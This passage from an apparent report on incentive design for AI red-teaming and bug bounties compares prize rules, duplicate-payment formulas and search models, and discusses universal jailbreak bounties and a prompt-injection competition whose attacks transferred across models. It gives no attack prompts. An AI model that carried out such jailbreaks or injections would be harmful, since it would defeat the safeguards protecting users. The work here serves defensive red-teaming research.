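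An organiser could rank the other 335 by partial progress. More often, the rules set a standard that entrants must meet, and the organiser keeps any prize for which nobody qualifies. Drugov and colleagues mention a 2004 race for driverless cars held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The course was 142 miles long and the best car covered only 7.32 miles, so DARPA kept the prize.

A standard changes the best way to divide the money. How it does so depends on whether participants choose how hard to work, as in the tournaments discussed so far, or only whether to search at all.

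### Competing against a rival or against the standard

Drugov and colleagues add a minimum score, ρ, to the usual tournament. Performance is still effort plus luck, and the organiser pays by rank, but only among participants who reach ρ. If everyone chooses effort e*, a participant needs luck of at least t = ρ − e* to qualify.

Suppose there is one prize and the standard is 60. If Bruno's best rival scores 40, a little more effort helps Bruno only if he would otherwise fall just short of 60. If the best rival scores 90, it helps only if he would otherwise fall just short of 90. His incentive therefore depends on how likely his luck is to land near the higher of two values, the threshold t and the luck M of his luckiest rival:

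B₁ = E[f(max(M, t))],

where f is the density of the noise. For a gap between rank r and rank r + 1, the rival who matters is the one ranked r among the others. If everyone who qualifies receives the same fixed payment, no rival matters and the incentive per unit of payment is f(t).

If the density has a single peak, or mode, as the normal distribution does, this formula implies that contestants exert the most effort when the threshold t is at the mode, the most common level of performance, whatever the prizes are. When t is below the mode, raising it means that some contestants who would have had to beat an unlucky rival must clear the threshold instead. Results are more crowded there, so a bit more effort is more likely to make the difference. Raising t beyond the mode moves it to where results are sparser, so extra effort is less likely to matter.

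Half the participants meet this standard if the noise is symmetric, and more than half if very good luck is more common than equally bad luck. The share doesn't depend on the prizes or the number of participants. An organiser who cares about the payout as well as the effort should set a higher standard, because fewer participants then earn money.

When the density has several peaks, the best standard is at the highest peak or at one further to the right. It never becomes stricter as the organiser splits the budget into a larger number of equal prizes. In one example with three participants and three peaks, the best standard is at the rightmost peak for a single prize and at the middle peak for two or three equal prizes.

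In a race to be first, the standard is a deadline. Drugov and colleagues show that the best deadline equals the average time a participant needs at the chosen effort, so about 63 per cent would finish in time. If each unit of effort costs the same, effort per participant is then

(n − 1)/n² + exp(−n)/n²

as a share of the prize. The second term is the effect of the deadline. It adds 13.5 per cent to effort with two participants, 2.5 per cent with three and almost nothing with ten. In a larger field, at least one rival nearly always finishes in time, and the deadline rarely decides who wins.

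### One prize or equal payments

When the standard is at the mode, the failure-rate rule still applies, with two changes. A single prize is best if the failure rate increases over the range above the standard, whatever it does below. With several modes, this also requires that the highest mode be the best standard for a single prize. If the failure rate falls over the whole range, everyone who qualifies should receive the same amount, including the person in last place.

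The table gives the incentive for ten participants, calculated from these formulas.

| Noise | Share who meet the best standard | One prize | A tenth of the budget to each qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | 50% | 0.154 | 0.040 |
| Gumbel | 63% | 0.090 | 0.037 |
| Exponential (λ = 1) | 100% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Pareto | 100% | 0.018 | 0.100 |

Ten equal prizes produce no effort unless contestants must meet a standard to win one. With a standard, they give slightly more incentive under Pareto noise than nine equal prizes do without one (0.091). The Pareto density is highest at the lowest possible luck, so the standard is set at the score of someone who works as hard as intended and has the worst possible luck. Everyone who does the intended work is paid, and anyone who does less risks missing the standard. Contestants no longer compete with each other, so the organiser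 might as well offer individual bonuses.

In this scheme, which Drugov and colleagues call "equal prize sharing", each qualifier receives 1/n of the budget, where n is the number of participants. With 10,000 dollars, ten participants and three qualifiers, the organiser pays 3,000 dollars and keeps 7,000, whereas a split pot would pay out the whole 10,000. The scheme is closer to what this report calls full payment per finding, with a price of 1,000 dollars in this example and a limit of one payment per person.

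Splitting the pot pays the same as fixed tenths when everybody qualifies, as they do at the best standard under DFR noise. The organiser could then also give the whole budget to one qualifier drawn at random, which helps if the prize is indivisible. At a stricter standard, a random draw has the same average payments as a split pot, but not the same as fixed tenths.

This limits how far the DFR result applies to bounties. Under that result, an organiser should pay everyone who worked as intended, however unlucky they were, and in a search for flaws the unluckiest participants find nothing. The organiser would therefore have to measure partial progress and pay for it. A rule that pays only for valid findings is much stricter.

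### When few people qualify

Suppose only one participant in ten meets the standard. The incentive from a split pot then has a simple form. Someone who qualifies expects to share with however many others also qualify, and averaging over that number gives

h(t) × (1 − F(t)ⁿ) / n,

where h is the failure rate and 1 − F(t)ⁿ is the chance that at least one person qualifies. With ten participants, that chance is 65 per cent.

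| Noise, with one in ten qualifying | One prize | Split pot | A tenth of the budget to each qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| Exponential (λ = 1) | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| Pareto | 0.0055 | 0.0065 | 0.0010 |

Whether a single prize or a split pot gives more incentive still depends on the shape of the noise, but the difference is small. The single prize gives 6 per cent more incentive under normal noise, and the split pot gives 18 per cent more under Pareto noise. The two rules pay differently only when two or more people qualify, which happens about a quarter of the time.

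Fixed prizes of a tenth of the budget each do badly under all three kinds of noise, because the organiser expects to pay out only 10 per cent of the budget. Even under Pareto noise, two fixed prizes of half the budget each give 0.0044, less than a single prize. Drugov and colleagues note that fixed equal payments may no longer be best under DFR noise once the standard moves away from the mode. If the noise is log-convex, as Pareto noise is, a true split pot is best at every standard.

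Larger fixed payments solve the problem of the unspent budget. Under either a split pot or a fixed price, the incentive equals h(t)/n times the organiser's expected payout. A fixed price of 6,513 dollars per qualifier therefore gives the same incentive and average cost as a split pot of 10,000 dollars. But the organiser would owe 65,130 dollars if all ten succeeded, so the choice between these two rules is mainly about who bears the risk.

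### Severity thresholds and partial jailbreaks

A severity threshold is a standard, and a strict one can reduce effort substantially. Under normally distributed noise with ten participants and one prize, the incentive is 0.154 when half the participants can meet the threshold, 0.121 when one in ten can, and 0.026 when one in a hundred can. With quadratic effort costs, the strictest threshold reduces effort by 83 per cent compared with the most lenient, because very few participants are close enough to the threshold for another hour of work to make a difference.

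Paying for partial results lowers the standard a finding must meet to earn money. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and, at its discretion, smaller awards for partial successes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays on a sliding scale up to $35,000.

Drugov and colleagues prove that a sliding scale can't do better than a ranking, even though it uses more information, if the noise is log-concave or log-convex and the standard is at the mode. Their proof covers any rule that lets payments depend on everybody's exact score, as long as it treats participants alike, never pays anyone less for a better result and stays within the budget. No such rule draws out more effort than a single prize with the best standard under log-concave noise, or than equal payments to all who qualify under log-convex noise.

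The reason is the ratio −f′(x)/f(x), which measures how much more likely a result becomes when a participant works harder. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is x. An extra 0.01 of effort then makes a result with luck of 2 about 2 per cent more likely and a result with luck of 1 about 1 per cent more likely, so money is best spent on the very best results. Extra effort makes results with negative luck less likely, so paying for them would reward people for working less, and the standard at the mode excludes them.

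For Pareto noise, the ratio is 2/x, so modest results respond most to effort, and the organiser would ideally pay more for them than for outstanding ones. But participants would then hide part of what they had found, for example by submitting only half of a jailbreak. Equal payments are the closest the organiser can get to this ideal without giving participants a reason to hide findings.

These results don't rule out sliding scales. If the threshold is too strict, or the noise is neither log-concave nor log-convex, payments based on scores may draw out more effort, but they may also attract the wrong kind. The model includes only one kind of effort, so it can't show whether people would settle for a partial jailbreak instead of looking for a complete one. In the earlier classifier bounty, participants had no reason to seek more detail than the rules required.

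The model also works only if scores vary continuously. If the only possible outcomes are a valid finding or none, the most common result is usually none, and a standard set at that level would admit everybody. A different model treats success as all or nothing.

### Deciding whether to search

In the model of Gersbach and colleagues, an organiser invites n people to look for one flaw. Searching has a fixed cost that differs between people, and each person knows only their own. Anyone who searches finds the flaw with probability q, independently of the others. If several people find it, one of them, chosen at random, receives the prize V. Each person decides only whether to take part, because working harder does not raise their chance of finding the flaw.

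People with low costs search and people with high costs stay out. Let c* be the cost at which someone is indifferent, and G(c*) the share of people whose costs are no higher. The flaw comes to light with probability

P = 1 − (1 − qG(c*))ⁿ,

so the organiser expects to pay V × P. On average nG(c*) people search, all with the same chance of the prize, which gives

c* = V × P / (nG(c*)).

A larger prize or an easier flaw raises c*, and more invitations lower it.

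Risk-neutral participants value a random draw among the finders as much as a split pot, so the same people search under both rules and the flaw is equally likely to be found. The organiser pays V either way. Paying only the first finder is equivalent to a random draw if all finders are equally likely to be first. People who dislike risk prefer the split pot, so it would attract more of them for the same money.

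A set of smaller prizes fixed in advance is the one rule that differs. Suppose ten people search, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, and the budget is $10,000.

- A single prize or a split pot pays out 6,513 dollars on average, or 651 per searcher.
- Two fixed prizes of 5,000 dollars pay out 4,576 dollars on average, or 458 per searcher, because the organiser keeps the second prize unless at least two people succeed.
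- Ten fixed prizes of 1,000 dollars pay out 1,000 dollars on average, or 100 per searcher.

An organiser pays an m-th prize only if at least m people find the flaw, which is never more likely than at least one person finding it. Moving money from a lower prize to the first therefore raises the average payment and brings in people with higher costs. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that, for a given budget, winner-take-all maximises the chance that somebody finds the flaw, and n equal prizes minimise it. The split pot has the same advantage over smaller prizes.

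### The chance of a finding and what it costs

A higher chance of success isn't necessarily worth the extra money. Gersbach and colleagues give an example with two people in which the flaw is worth W = 2 to the organiser, the budget is V = 1, anyone who searches is certain to succeed (q = 1), and search costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

If the whole budget goes to first prize, people search when their cost is at most 2/3. The chance that at least one person searches is 1 − (1/3)² = 8/9, or about 0.89. The organiser gains 2 − 1 = 1 when that happens, so the average gain is also about 0.89. If the first prize is 3/4 and the second 1/4, the cut-off falls to 3/5 and the chance of a finding falls to 0.84. The average payment falls by more, from about 0.89 to 0.72, so the organiser's average gain rises to 2 × 0.84 − 0.72 = 0.96.

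| Prizes | Share of people who search | Chance of a finding | Average payment | Organiser's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 67% | 89% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3/4 and 1/4 | 60% | 84% | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 50% | 75% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2/3 and 0 | 50% | 75% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last two rows, calculated from the same formulas, show why this is weak support for multiple prizes. Two prizes of 1/2 do even better, but so does a single prize of 2/3. A second prize helps only because the organiser often doesn't have to pay it. Offering less money has the same effect, so an organiser who can choose the size of the prize never needs more than one.

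The result also depends on how much the flaw is worth. In this example, spending the whole budget on first prize is best when W is at least four times V. A laboratory that would hold back a model because of a universal jailbreak probably values the discovery at far more than four times a typical bounty, so maximizing the chance of success is a reasonable goal.

### Larger crowds

Inviting more people doesn't guarantee a finding, even if the flaw certainly exists. Suppose the prize is 10,000 dollars and each searcher has a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw. If search costs range uniformly from 0 to 10,000 dollars, the chance that someone finds it is 78 per cent with ten invitations and over 99 per cent with a hundred. If they range uniformly from 2,500 to 12,500 dollars, the chance is 48 per cent with ten invitations, 74 per cent with a hundred and 79 per cent with a thousand, and it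 stays below 80 per cent however many people the organiser invites.

The limit exists because searchers as a group can't expect to receive more than 10,000 dollars and each spends at least 2,500, so on average no more than four people can find searching worthwhile. As the number of invitations grows, the average number of searchers approaches about 3.2, and sometimes all of them fail. Doubling the prize to 20,000 dollars raises the limit to 98 per cent, which no number of invitations could do. The limit disappears only if some people can search at practically no cost or enjoy it enough to do it for nothing.

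More invitations can lower the chance of a finding. In another example from Gersbach and colleagues, everyone who searches succeeds, but searching costs most people nearly as much as the prize is worth. With two invitations, 17 per cent of people search and the chance of a finding is 31.1 per cent. With four, the prospect of sharing the prize deters so many that only 8 per cent search, and the chance falls to 29.2 per cent. It then rises slowly, to 29.9 per cent with six.

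The fall is small, and it requires a flaw that is fairly easy to find. Under the condition Gersbach and colleagues derive, it can happen with these costs only if each searcher has more than about a 9 per cent chance of success. With costs spread uniformly from zero, the threshold is about 72 per cent. An organiser looking for a rare universal jailbreak therefore has little reason to worry that invitations will cause such a fall.

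There is some field evidence that paying a crowd can discourage other searchers. *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) studies the Internet Bug Bounty, which began paying outsiders for flaws in the programming language Python in 2013. Python's maintainers afterwards reported fewer bugs relative to the maintainers of Java, which the bounty didn't cover. One likely reason is that the remaining bugs had become harder to find. Since the maintainers don't claim the rewards, this supports crowding out in general more than the particular mechanism in the search model. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026) raises a similar concern with a model in which hackers can attack the firm as well as help it, and the firm also searches for flaws itself. More participants can then make a bounty less attractive to the firm, and the best reward sometimes falls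 as the crowd grows.

### Why the shape of the noise matters in only one of the models

In a tournament with a standard, the value of another hour's work depends on how many results lie just below the standard or just below a rival's result. Two kinds of noise can therefore give very different incentives even if both give a one-in-ten chance of qualifying. In the earlier table, for example, the incentives for a single prize are 0.121 and 0.0055.

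In the search model, nobody chooses that extra hour. Luck affects decisions only through the probability q, so a one-in-ten chance leads to the same decisions whether it comes from a normal or a Pareto distribution. The failure rate has no effect because there are no scores to compare and no near ties. The distribution of search costs does matter, since it determines how many more people join when the expected payment rises. This remains true with several independent flaws, a case that *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) develops to study planted bugs.

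In real contests, people decide both whether to start and how much effort to put in. Many people invited to the first classifier bounty never actively participated, and entrants in the prompt-injection competition differed greatly in how much they did. The search model fits best when most of the work is in getting started, for instance because participants must first learn an unfamiliar system. When people can start easily and stop at any time, the value of another hour matters more, and so does the shape of the noise distribution, which affects that value.

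## Duplicates: several participants find the same flaw

In the search model above, there is only one flaw to find, so participants decide only whether to look. Real programs have many flaws, and participants also decide where to look. If they look in the same places, they report the same flaws, and the duplicates add nothing to coverage.

Coverage grows more slowly than effort because participants find some of the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each participant has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each one. On average, five participants make 50 finds, of which 41 are distinct flaws and nine are duplicates. Ten participants make 100 finds, of which 65 are distinct flaws and 35 are duplicates. Doubling the number of participants raises coverage by 59 per cent and nearly quadruples the number of duplicates.

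In this example people search at random. A payment rule can make the overlap worse by drawing them to the same flaws.

### An easy flaw and a hard one

Suppose Ada and Bruno each have time to look for one flaw. Whatever the other person does, each finds the easy flaw with probability 0.8 if they look for it, and the hard one with probability 0.3. The organiser cares equally about both flaws and pays a bounty of 1 to the first person to find each. Ada and Bruno are equally fast, so splitting the bounty when they both find the same flaw would again give the same average payments.

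If both look for the easy flaw, Ada can expect

0.8 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.48,

because Bruno fails a fifth of the time and she otherwise gets half the bounty on average. Switching to the hard flaw would bring her 0.3, so she stays, and so does Bruno. At least one of them finds the easy flaw with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and nobody finds the hard one. If they had searched separately, they would have found 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 flaws on average with the same effort.

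Bruno's expected pay exceeds his contribution. By joining Ada on the easy flaw, he raises the expected number of flaws found from 0.8 to 0.96, an increase of only 0.16, but he can expect to earn 0.48. The other 0.32 comes from Ada, whose expected payment falls from 0.8 to 0.48.

Paying every finder in full gives participants even more reason to crowd onto the easy flaw. It is worth 0.8 to each participant even if the other also finds it, while the hard flaw is worth 0.3. The advantage of the easy flaw grows from 0.18 to 0.5, and the organiser pays an average of 1.6 for an average of 0.96 distinct flaws.

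Awarding prizes by rank still leads both people to look for the easy flaw, whether the organiser chooses winner-take-all or equal prizes. Suppose the organiser awards a single prize of 1 for the best finding, ranks the hard flaw above the easy one and settles ties by lot. If both look for the easy flaw, each again expects 0.48. Someone who switches to the hard flaw wins whenever they find it, but that happens only 30 per cent of the time, so they expect just 0.3. Two equal prizes of 1/2, one for each person with a valid finding, are the same as full payment at half the amount, so looking for the easy flaw is worth 0.4, compared with 0.15 for the hard one.

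### Bounties that separate the participants

One remedy is a larger bounty on the hard flaw. If it is worth B, someone who leaves the easy flaw to a rival expects 0.3 × B, which is at least 0.48 when B is 1.6 or more. A bounty above about 3.1 is too large, because both people then prefer to look for the hard flaw even if they have to compete for it, and expected coverage falls to 0.51.

Under full payment, no bounty reliably gets the two participants to choose different flaws. Neither loses anything when the other makes the same choice, so both choose the easy flaw if B is below 2.67 and the hard one if it is above.

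Where people look depends only on the ratio of the two bounties, so the organiser could instead cut the bounty for the easy flaw to 0.625. The organiser would then pay an average of 0.8 for 1.1 flaws, compared with 0.96 for 0.96 flaws under equal bounties. This works only if an expected payment of 0.3 is still enough to make someone look for the hard flaw. The organiser also has to know in advance how hard each flaw is to find, which is harder to judge than how much damage it could do.

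Paying only for unique finds requires no such knowledge. If Ada and Bruno both look for the easy flaw, Ada earns money only when she succeeds and he fails, so she expects 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The hard flaw is worth 0.3, so one of them has a reason to switch. The 0.16 is also exactly what the second searcher adds to coverage. The two amounts match in general because a participant adds a flaw to the total only when nobody else finds it.

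Ada and Bruno still have to settle who takes which flaw, and each would rather have the easy one to themselves. If they choose at random without consulting each other, they sometimes choose the same one. Their best strategy is then for each to pick the easy flaw 81 per cent of the time, which yields 0.99 flaws on average. They would also choose this way in equilibrium if the organiser paid only for unique finds. The organiser has to assign the targets or let participants claim them to get the full 1.1.

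### Duplicate formulas in audit contests

On bug-bounty platforms, usually only the first report of a flaw earns a reward. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) adds that the flaw must also be new to the organisation, so a participant can go unpaid because the vendor's own staff found it first.

Audit contests use a different rule. In these contests, a crowd examines a piece of software, usually code that runs on a blockchain, for a fixed period and shares a fixed pool of money. Code4rena's *Awarding* sets out a typical formula. If n people report the same high-risk flaw, each receives

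10 × 0.85^(n−1) / n

points, and for a medium-risk flaw the 10 becomes a 3. The best report of each flaw earns 30 per cent more. Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* gives

5 × 0.9^(n−1) / n

points for a high-risk flaw and a fifth of that for a medium-risk one. On both platforms, each participant's share of the points determines their share of the pool. A duplicate therefore reduces a finder's payment twice, because more people share the points for that flaw and there are fewer points to share.

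Suppose a competition has a $10,000 pool and two high-risk flaws. Chen alone finds the first, and one, two or five other people find the second. The table shows the payment to each finder of the second flaw, calculated from the two formulas.

| Finders of the second flaw | Code4rena, best report | Code4rena, each other report | Sherlock, each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | – | 5,000 |
| 2 | 2,426 | 1,866 | 2,368 |
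| 5 | 732 | 563 | 792 |

As the number of other finders goes from one to five, Chen's payment rises from 5,000 dollars to 7,014 under Code4rena's formula and to 6,038 under Sherlock's. The Code4rena figures exclude two bonuses for top competitors, each worth 10 per cent of the pool. One goes to whoever does best on findings that few others made, and the other to whoever has the most valid findings, including duplicates.

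The differences become much larger when many participants report the same flaw. In one Code4rena example, the only finder of a high-risk flaw earns $4,799, while a flaw with 19 reports pays about $17 for each fully satisfactory report.

Other platforms have similar rules. HackenProof multiplies the value of a finding by the same factor of 0.9. Cantina's published formula would give two finders of a high-risk flaw 5.6 points each and three finders 3.8 each, but Cantina's worked examples give 4.5 and 2.7, which fit the 0.9 rule. Nethermind's *Reward Distribution*, written for a contest among AI agents, starts a high-risk finding at a weight of 16 and subtracts 1 for each duplicate until the weight reaches 4. Five finders share 75 per cent of the original weight, compared with 66 per cent under Sherlock's formula and 52 per cent under Code4rena's.

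The two best-known formulas may soon fall out of use. AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'* reports that Code4rena has announced it will shut down, and Sherlock now files its contest rules, including its *Leaderboard Points Example*, under a heading that marks contests as deprecated.

### The same rules with ten participants

The shrinking factors make little difference in the example with Ada and Bruno, but they matter more when many participants find the same flaw. Two people who look for the easy flaw expect 0.43 each under Code4rena's factor and 0.45 under Sherlock's, still well above 0.3.

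Suppose ten people each choose one of two flaws to look for, and a flaw is worth 1 to a sole finder. The table shows how many people look for each flaw once nobody can gain by switching. It treats points as money and leaves out Code4rena's bonuses.

| Rule | Easy flaw | Hard flaw | Flaws found, average | Total paid, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment to every finder | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
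| First finder or split pot | 6 | 4 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Split with a factor of 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1.83 | 1.50 |
| Split with a factor of 0.85 | 4 | 6 | 1.88 | 1.46 |
| Unique finds only | 3 | 7 | 1.91 | 0.34 |

Coverage is highest when three people look for the easy flaw and seven look for the hard one, and paying only for unique finds produces this division. The ordinary first-finder rule still achieves 92 per cent of that coverage, because when six people are already competing for one bounty, a seventh can expect to earn little by joining them. Paying every finder in full does not discourage crowding in this way.

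Paying only for unique finds cuts each participant's expected pay to 0.034 (last column), about a fifth of what they would get under the first-finder rule, and many would stay away. To keep average pay the same, the organiser would have to offer bounties about five times as large. Shrinking factors are a compromise. They gain some coverage and reduce average pay by only 15 to 17 per cent. In a contest with a fixed pool, reducing points for duplicates doesn't save the organiser money, because the pool then goes to other findings.

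### Risk, withholding and collusion

These calculations assume that participants care only about average payments. People who dislike risk need a larger bounty to look for the hard flaw. If a payment of 4 is worth only twice as much to each of two participants as a payment of 1 (a square-root utility function), the hard bounty must be at least 2.56 under the first-finder rule, instead of 1.6. Under a split pot it must be at least 4.17, because sharing reduces the risk of getting nothing for the easy flaw and so encourages participants to crowd onto it.

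Rules that penalise duplicates can leave easy flaws unreported, because writing a report takes time and someone who expects many others to report the same flaw has little to gain. If Ada has found the easy flaw and knows that Bruno is also looking for it, a unique-only rule gives her a 20 per cent chance of payment. She won't write the report if she values the time it takes at more than 0.2, and Bruno may reason the same way.

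That is a serious drawback, because attackers are also likely to find easy flaws. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) make the corresponding point in *Taking Stock* about governments that keep flaws secret for their own use. The risk is lower if nobody else is likely to find the flaw. An organiser who thinks this way should not count all flaws equally. In the example with Ada and Bruno, the best outcome is for both to look for the easy flaw if it is more than about 1.9 times as important as the hard one.

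Sharing also removes the reason to report quickly. Under the first-finder rule, a participant who waits risks losing the whole prize. Cantina scores early and late reports the same, so a participant can withhold a finding until the deadline while the flaw remains open. This matters little if the code isn't yet in use. Code4rena makes an exception for critical flaws in live code to encourage prompt reports. When reports meet its special criteria, the other duplicates of the same flaw earn nothing.

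According to the security firm Electisec, Code4rena introduced its shrinking factor to stop people from submitting the same flaw through several accounts to collect a larger share. The factor deters only someone who expects to be the sole finder. If Ada alone has found a high-risk flaw, a second account reduces her total from 10 points to 8.5. If Bruno has found it too, the second account raises her total from 4.25 points to 4.82, because she now holds two of the three shares. If four others have found it, the second account raises her total by 42 per cent. Contests with many duplicates therefore need a separate way to check identities.

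Genuine finders have the opposite incentive, to combine their reports. If Ada and Bruno learn they have found the same flaw, they get 8.5 points between them by reporting separately and 10 by reporting as a team. Code4rena allows this and lists teamwork as one of the aims of its scoring. The temptation is much stronger under a unique-only rule, because two separate reports earn nothing, while a single report earns the full bounty, which the finders can divide. Such a deal costs the organiser money but doesn't reduce coverage. Under a plain split pot, finders have no reason to team up, because their combined payout is the same either way.

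Some platforms refuse to pay for duplicates and also lower the reputation score of participants who submit them. In a model by Zhou and Hui, such penalties can leave the firm worse off. Participants spend more time checking their reports and less time searching, which hurts a firm that is poor at finding flaws itself and so relies on outsiders. The penalty backfires when duplicates are rare or easy to process. Software that recognises duplicates always helps the firm unless it costs too much to install.

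### When two reports describe the same flaw

The more a duplicate reduces its finder's reward, the more people argue about what counts as a duplicate. On Code4rena, leaving bonuses aside, two high-risk findings earn their finders 10 points each if the judge considers them different and 4.25 each if the judge considers them the same.

Contests usually treat findings as duplicates if they share a root cause. Code4rena's judging criteria use this test and leave the grouping to the judge's discretion. CodeHawks, another contest platform, gives the example of a program that fails to check for an empty address. One participant reports that this can lead to a loss of funds and rates the flaw high-risk, while another reports only that users can lose precision and rates it low-risk. CodeHawks counts the two reports as duplicates.

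When two participants report the same flaw but only one identifies its serious consequence, equal payment would be generous to the other. Code4rena lets judges award 25, 50 or 75 per cent of a full share in such cases. This makes the reward fairer but adds another decision that participants can dispute.

Even a vendor's own records can overstate how often different parties find the same flaw. Herr and colleagues at first used the "duplicate" labels in the public bug database of Google's Chrome browser, but later found that many of these labels marked repeated reports by the same person or by Google's automatic testing system. After they checked the records by hand, the share of Chrome flaws that at least two parties had found fell by about three percentage points.

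### How often people find the same flaw

The corrected figures cover flaws of high or critical severity, plus medium-severity flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library. A flaw counts as rediscovered if at least two independent parties reported it.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Rediscovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
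| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These shares are probably too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once the vendor has published a fix, so the count leaves out later discoveries. Record-keeping was also inconsistent. For example, two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one.

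*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart from the research organisation RAND, found a much lower rate in the same year. It examined a private collection of flaws that vendors didn't yet know about. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had found 0.87 per cent of such flaws after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years.

The two studies sampled different kinds of flaws. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that somebody was keeping secret, which stay useful for years only if they are hard to find. Herr and colleagues used reported flaws, many of them from programs that paid for reports. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and told nobody. An organiser whose participants all search the same code in the same few weeks should expect more overlap than either study found.

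Rediscovery also varies with severity. In data that Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, gave Herr and colleagues, the rediscovery rate was 16.9 per cent for the most severe flaws and 28.1 and 25.8 per cent for the next two levels. The most severe flaws may be harder to find, as in the example with two flaws, but vendors may also fix them sooner, which leaves less time for a second report.

Submissions and the number of new researchers on Bugcrowd both rose at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many security researchers lost their jobs or went on leave. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, by Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, compared the months from March to May in each year from 2017 to 2021, according to a summary published by CEPR, a network of economists. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) says that valid duplicates rose disproportionately as a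 result, which lowered the reward a participant could expect for a valid report.

The second study, by Zrahia and colleagues, measures a similar effect in 86 programmes that were first open only to invited participants and then to everybody. Compared with programmes that stayed private, these received about 23 more reports a week after opening. Six of the additional reports described new flaws, seven were duplicates, and most of the rest were invalid. The increase faded over the following weeks.

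Neither result proves that participants crowd onto easy flaws. As the example with 100 flaws shows, duplicates rise much faster than coverage even if everybody searches at random. To detect crowding, an organiser would need to compare the actual number of duplicates with the number that random search would produce, given how hard each flaw is to find.

AI tools could increase overlap, because agents built on the same model may find the same flaws, or reduce it, because different systems may have different blind spots. In an August 2026 post, Sherlock describes a review of the blockchain software Heimdall V2 by more than 200 participants, including AI models, specialised AI auditors and human researchers. AI auditors had some of the highest coverage, but no single approach came close to finding everything the group found. Sherlock sells this kind of combined review, and the post gives no figures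 for the overlap. There seems to be no published duplicate rate for AI tools from 2025 or 2026, and reports of overwhelmed bounty programmes don't separate duplicates from invalid submissions.

### Overlapping jailbreaks

Two software problems are probably the same flaw if one change to the code removes both. This test doesn't work for AI models, because they have no faulty line of code to correct. Two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness, and one prompt may work on some forbidden requests and fail on others.

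*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* explains that the organisers of the prompt-injection competition removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model in the same scenario. An attack that differed by a single character counted as new, so the thousands of successful attacks may represent far fewer ideas.

The organisers identified attack strategies that transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios and to models from several developers. The number of findings depends heavily on what the organiser counts. The 63 near-identical attacks mentioned earlier amount to 63 findings if counted by text, 21 by scenario, nine by model and one by technique.

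Some attacks don't transfer between models. The organisers published 95 successful attacks on the open model Qwen that failed against all the closed models in the competition. They also warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are.

The duplicate formulas are harder to apply when one technique works on several models or scenarios. If a contest pays for every combination of model and scenario, one technique can win dozens of payments, and participants have more reason to reuse it than to look for another. If all uses of a technique count as a single finding, a jailbreak that works on nine models earns no more than one that works on a single model, although it is more dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to pay once for each technique and base the amount on how many models and scenarios it works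 on, with more for those that work on more.

The organiser still has to decide whether two participants have used the same technique. The organiser could train a defence against the first attack and see whether it also stops the second. This takes time, and the result may be uncertain because an attack that works once can fail when repeated. If two people found the same technique independently, the second report has some value, since it suggests that attackers could find the technique too.

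## Doubt about whether a flaw exists, and when to announce successes

When a laboratory opens a new model to red-teamers, often neither the laboratory nor the red-teamers know whether a universal jailbreak exists. Every failed attempt is then evidence that none exists, and the organiser has to decide how much participants should learn about each other's results. That decision affects whether the prize should go to one person or to several.

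### How doubt links the outcomes

Suppose a flaw exists with probability 0.8, and anyone who looks for an existing flaw finds it with probability 0.7, whatever the others do. Bruno then fails 44 per cent of the time. If Ada has already failed, the chance that Bruno fails too is 62 per cent, because her failure suggests that there may be no flaw. The theorem assumes that one person's luck is independent of another's, which is not true here even though the two searches share only their target.

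The same doubt makes a group's discovery rate fall over time. Let p be the initial probability that the flaw exists, n the number of participants, and λ the constant rate at which each of them finds an existing flaw. If nobody has succeeded after t days, the probability that the flaw exists has dropped to

p × exp(−nλt) / (p × exp(−nλt) + 1 − p).

The group makes its first discovery at a rate of nλ times this probability. The rate falls even if everyone keeps working as hard and as well as on the first day.

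The table shows an example with ten participants and a 50 per cent chance that a universal jailbreak exists. If one does, each participant finds it at a rate of 2 per cent a day.

| Days without success | Probability of a jailbreak, given that all ten have failed | Probability of a jailbreak, given only one's own failure | Group's discovery rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10.0% |
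| 5 | 27% | 48% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 12% | 45% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 2% | 40% | 0.4% |

This falling rate, like those of the pooled targets discussed earlier, is no reason to apply the DFR half of the theorem. The middle columns matter more for prizes. After ten days, someone who knows that all ten have failed puts the chance that a jailbreak exists at 12 per cent, while someone who knows only of their own failure puts it at 45 per cent and has much more reason to continue.

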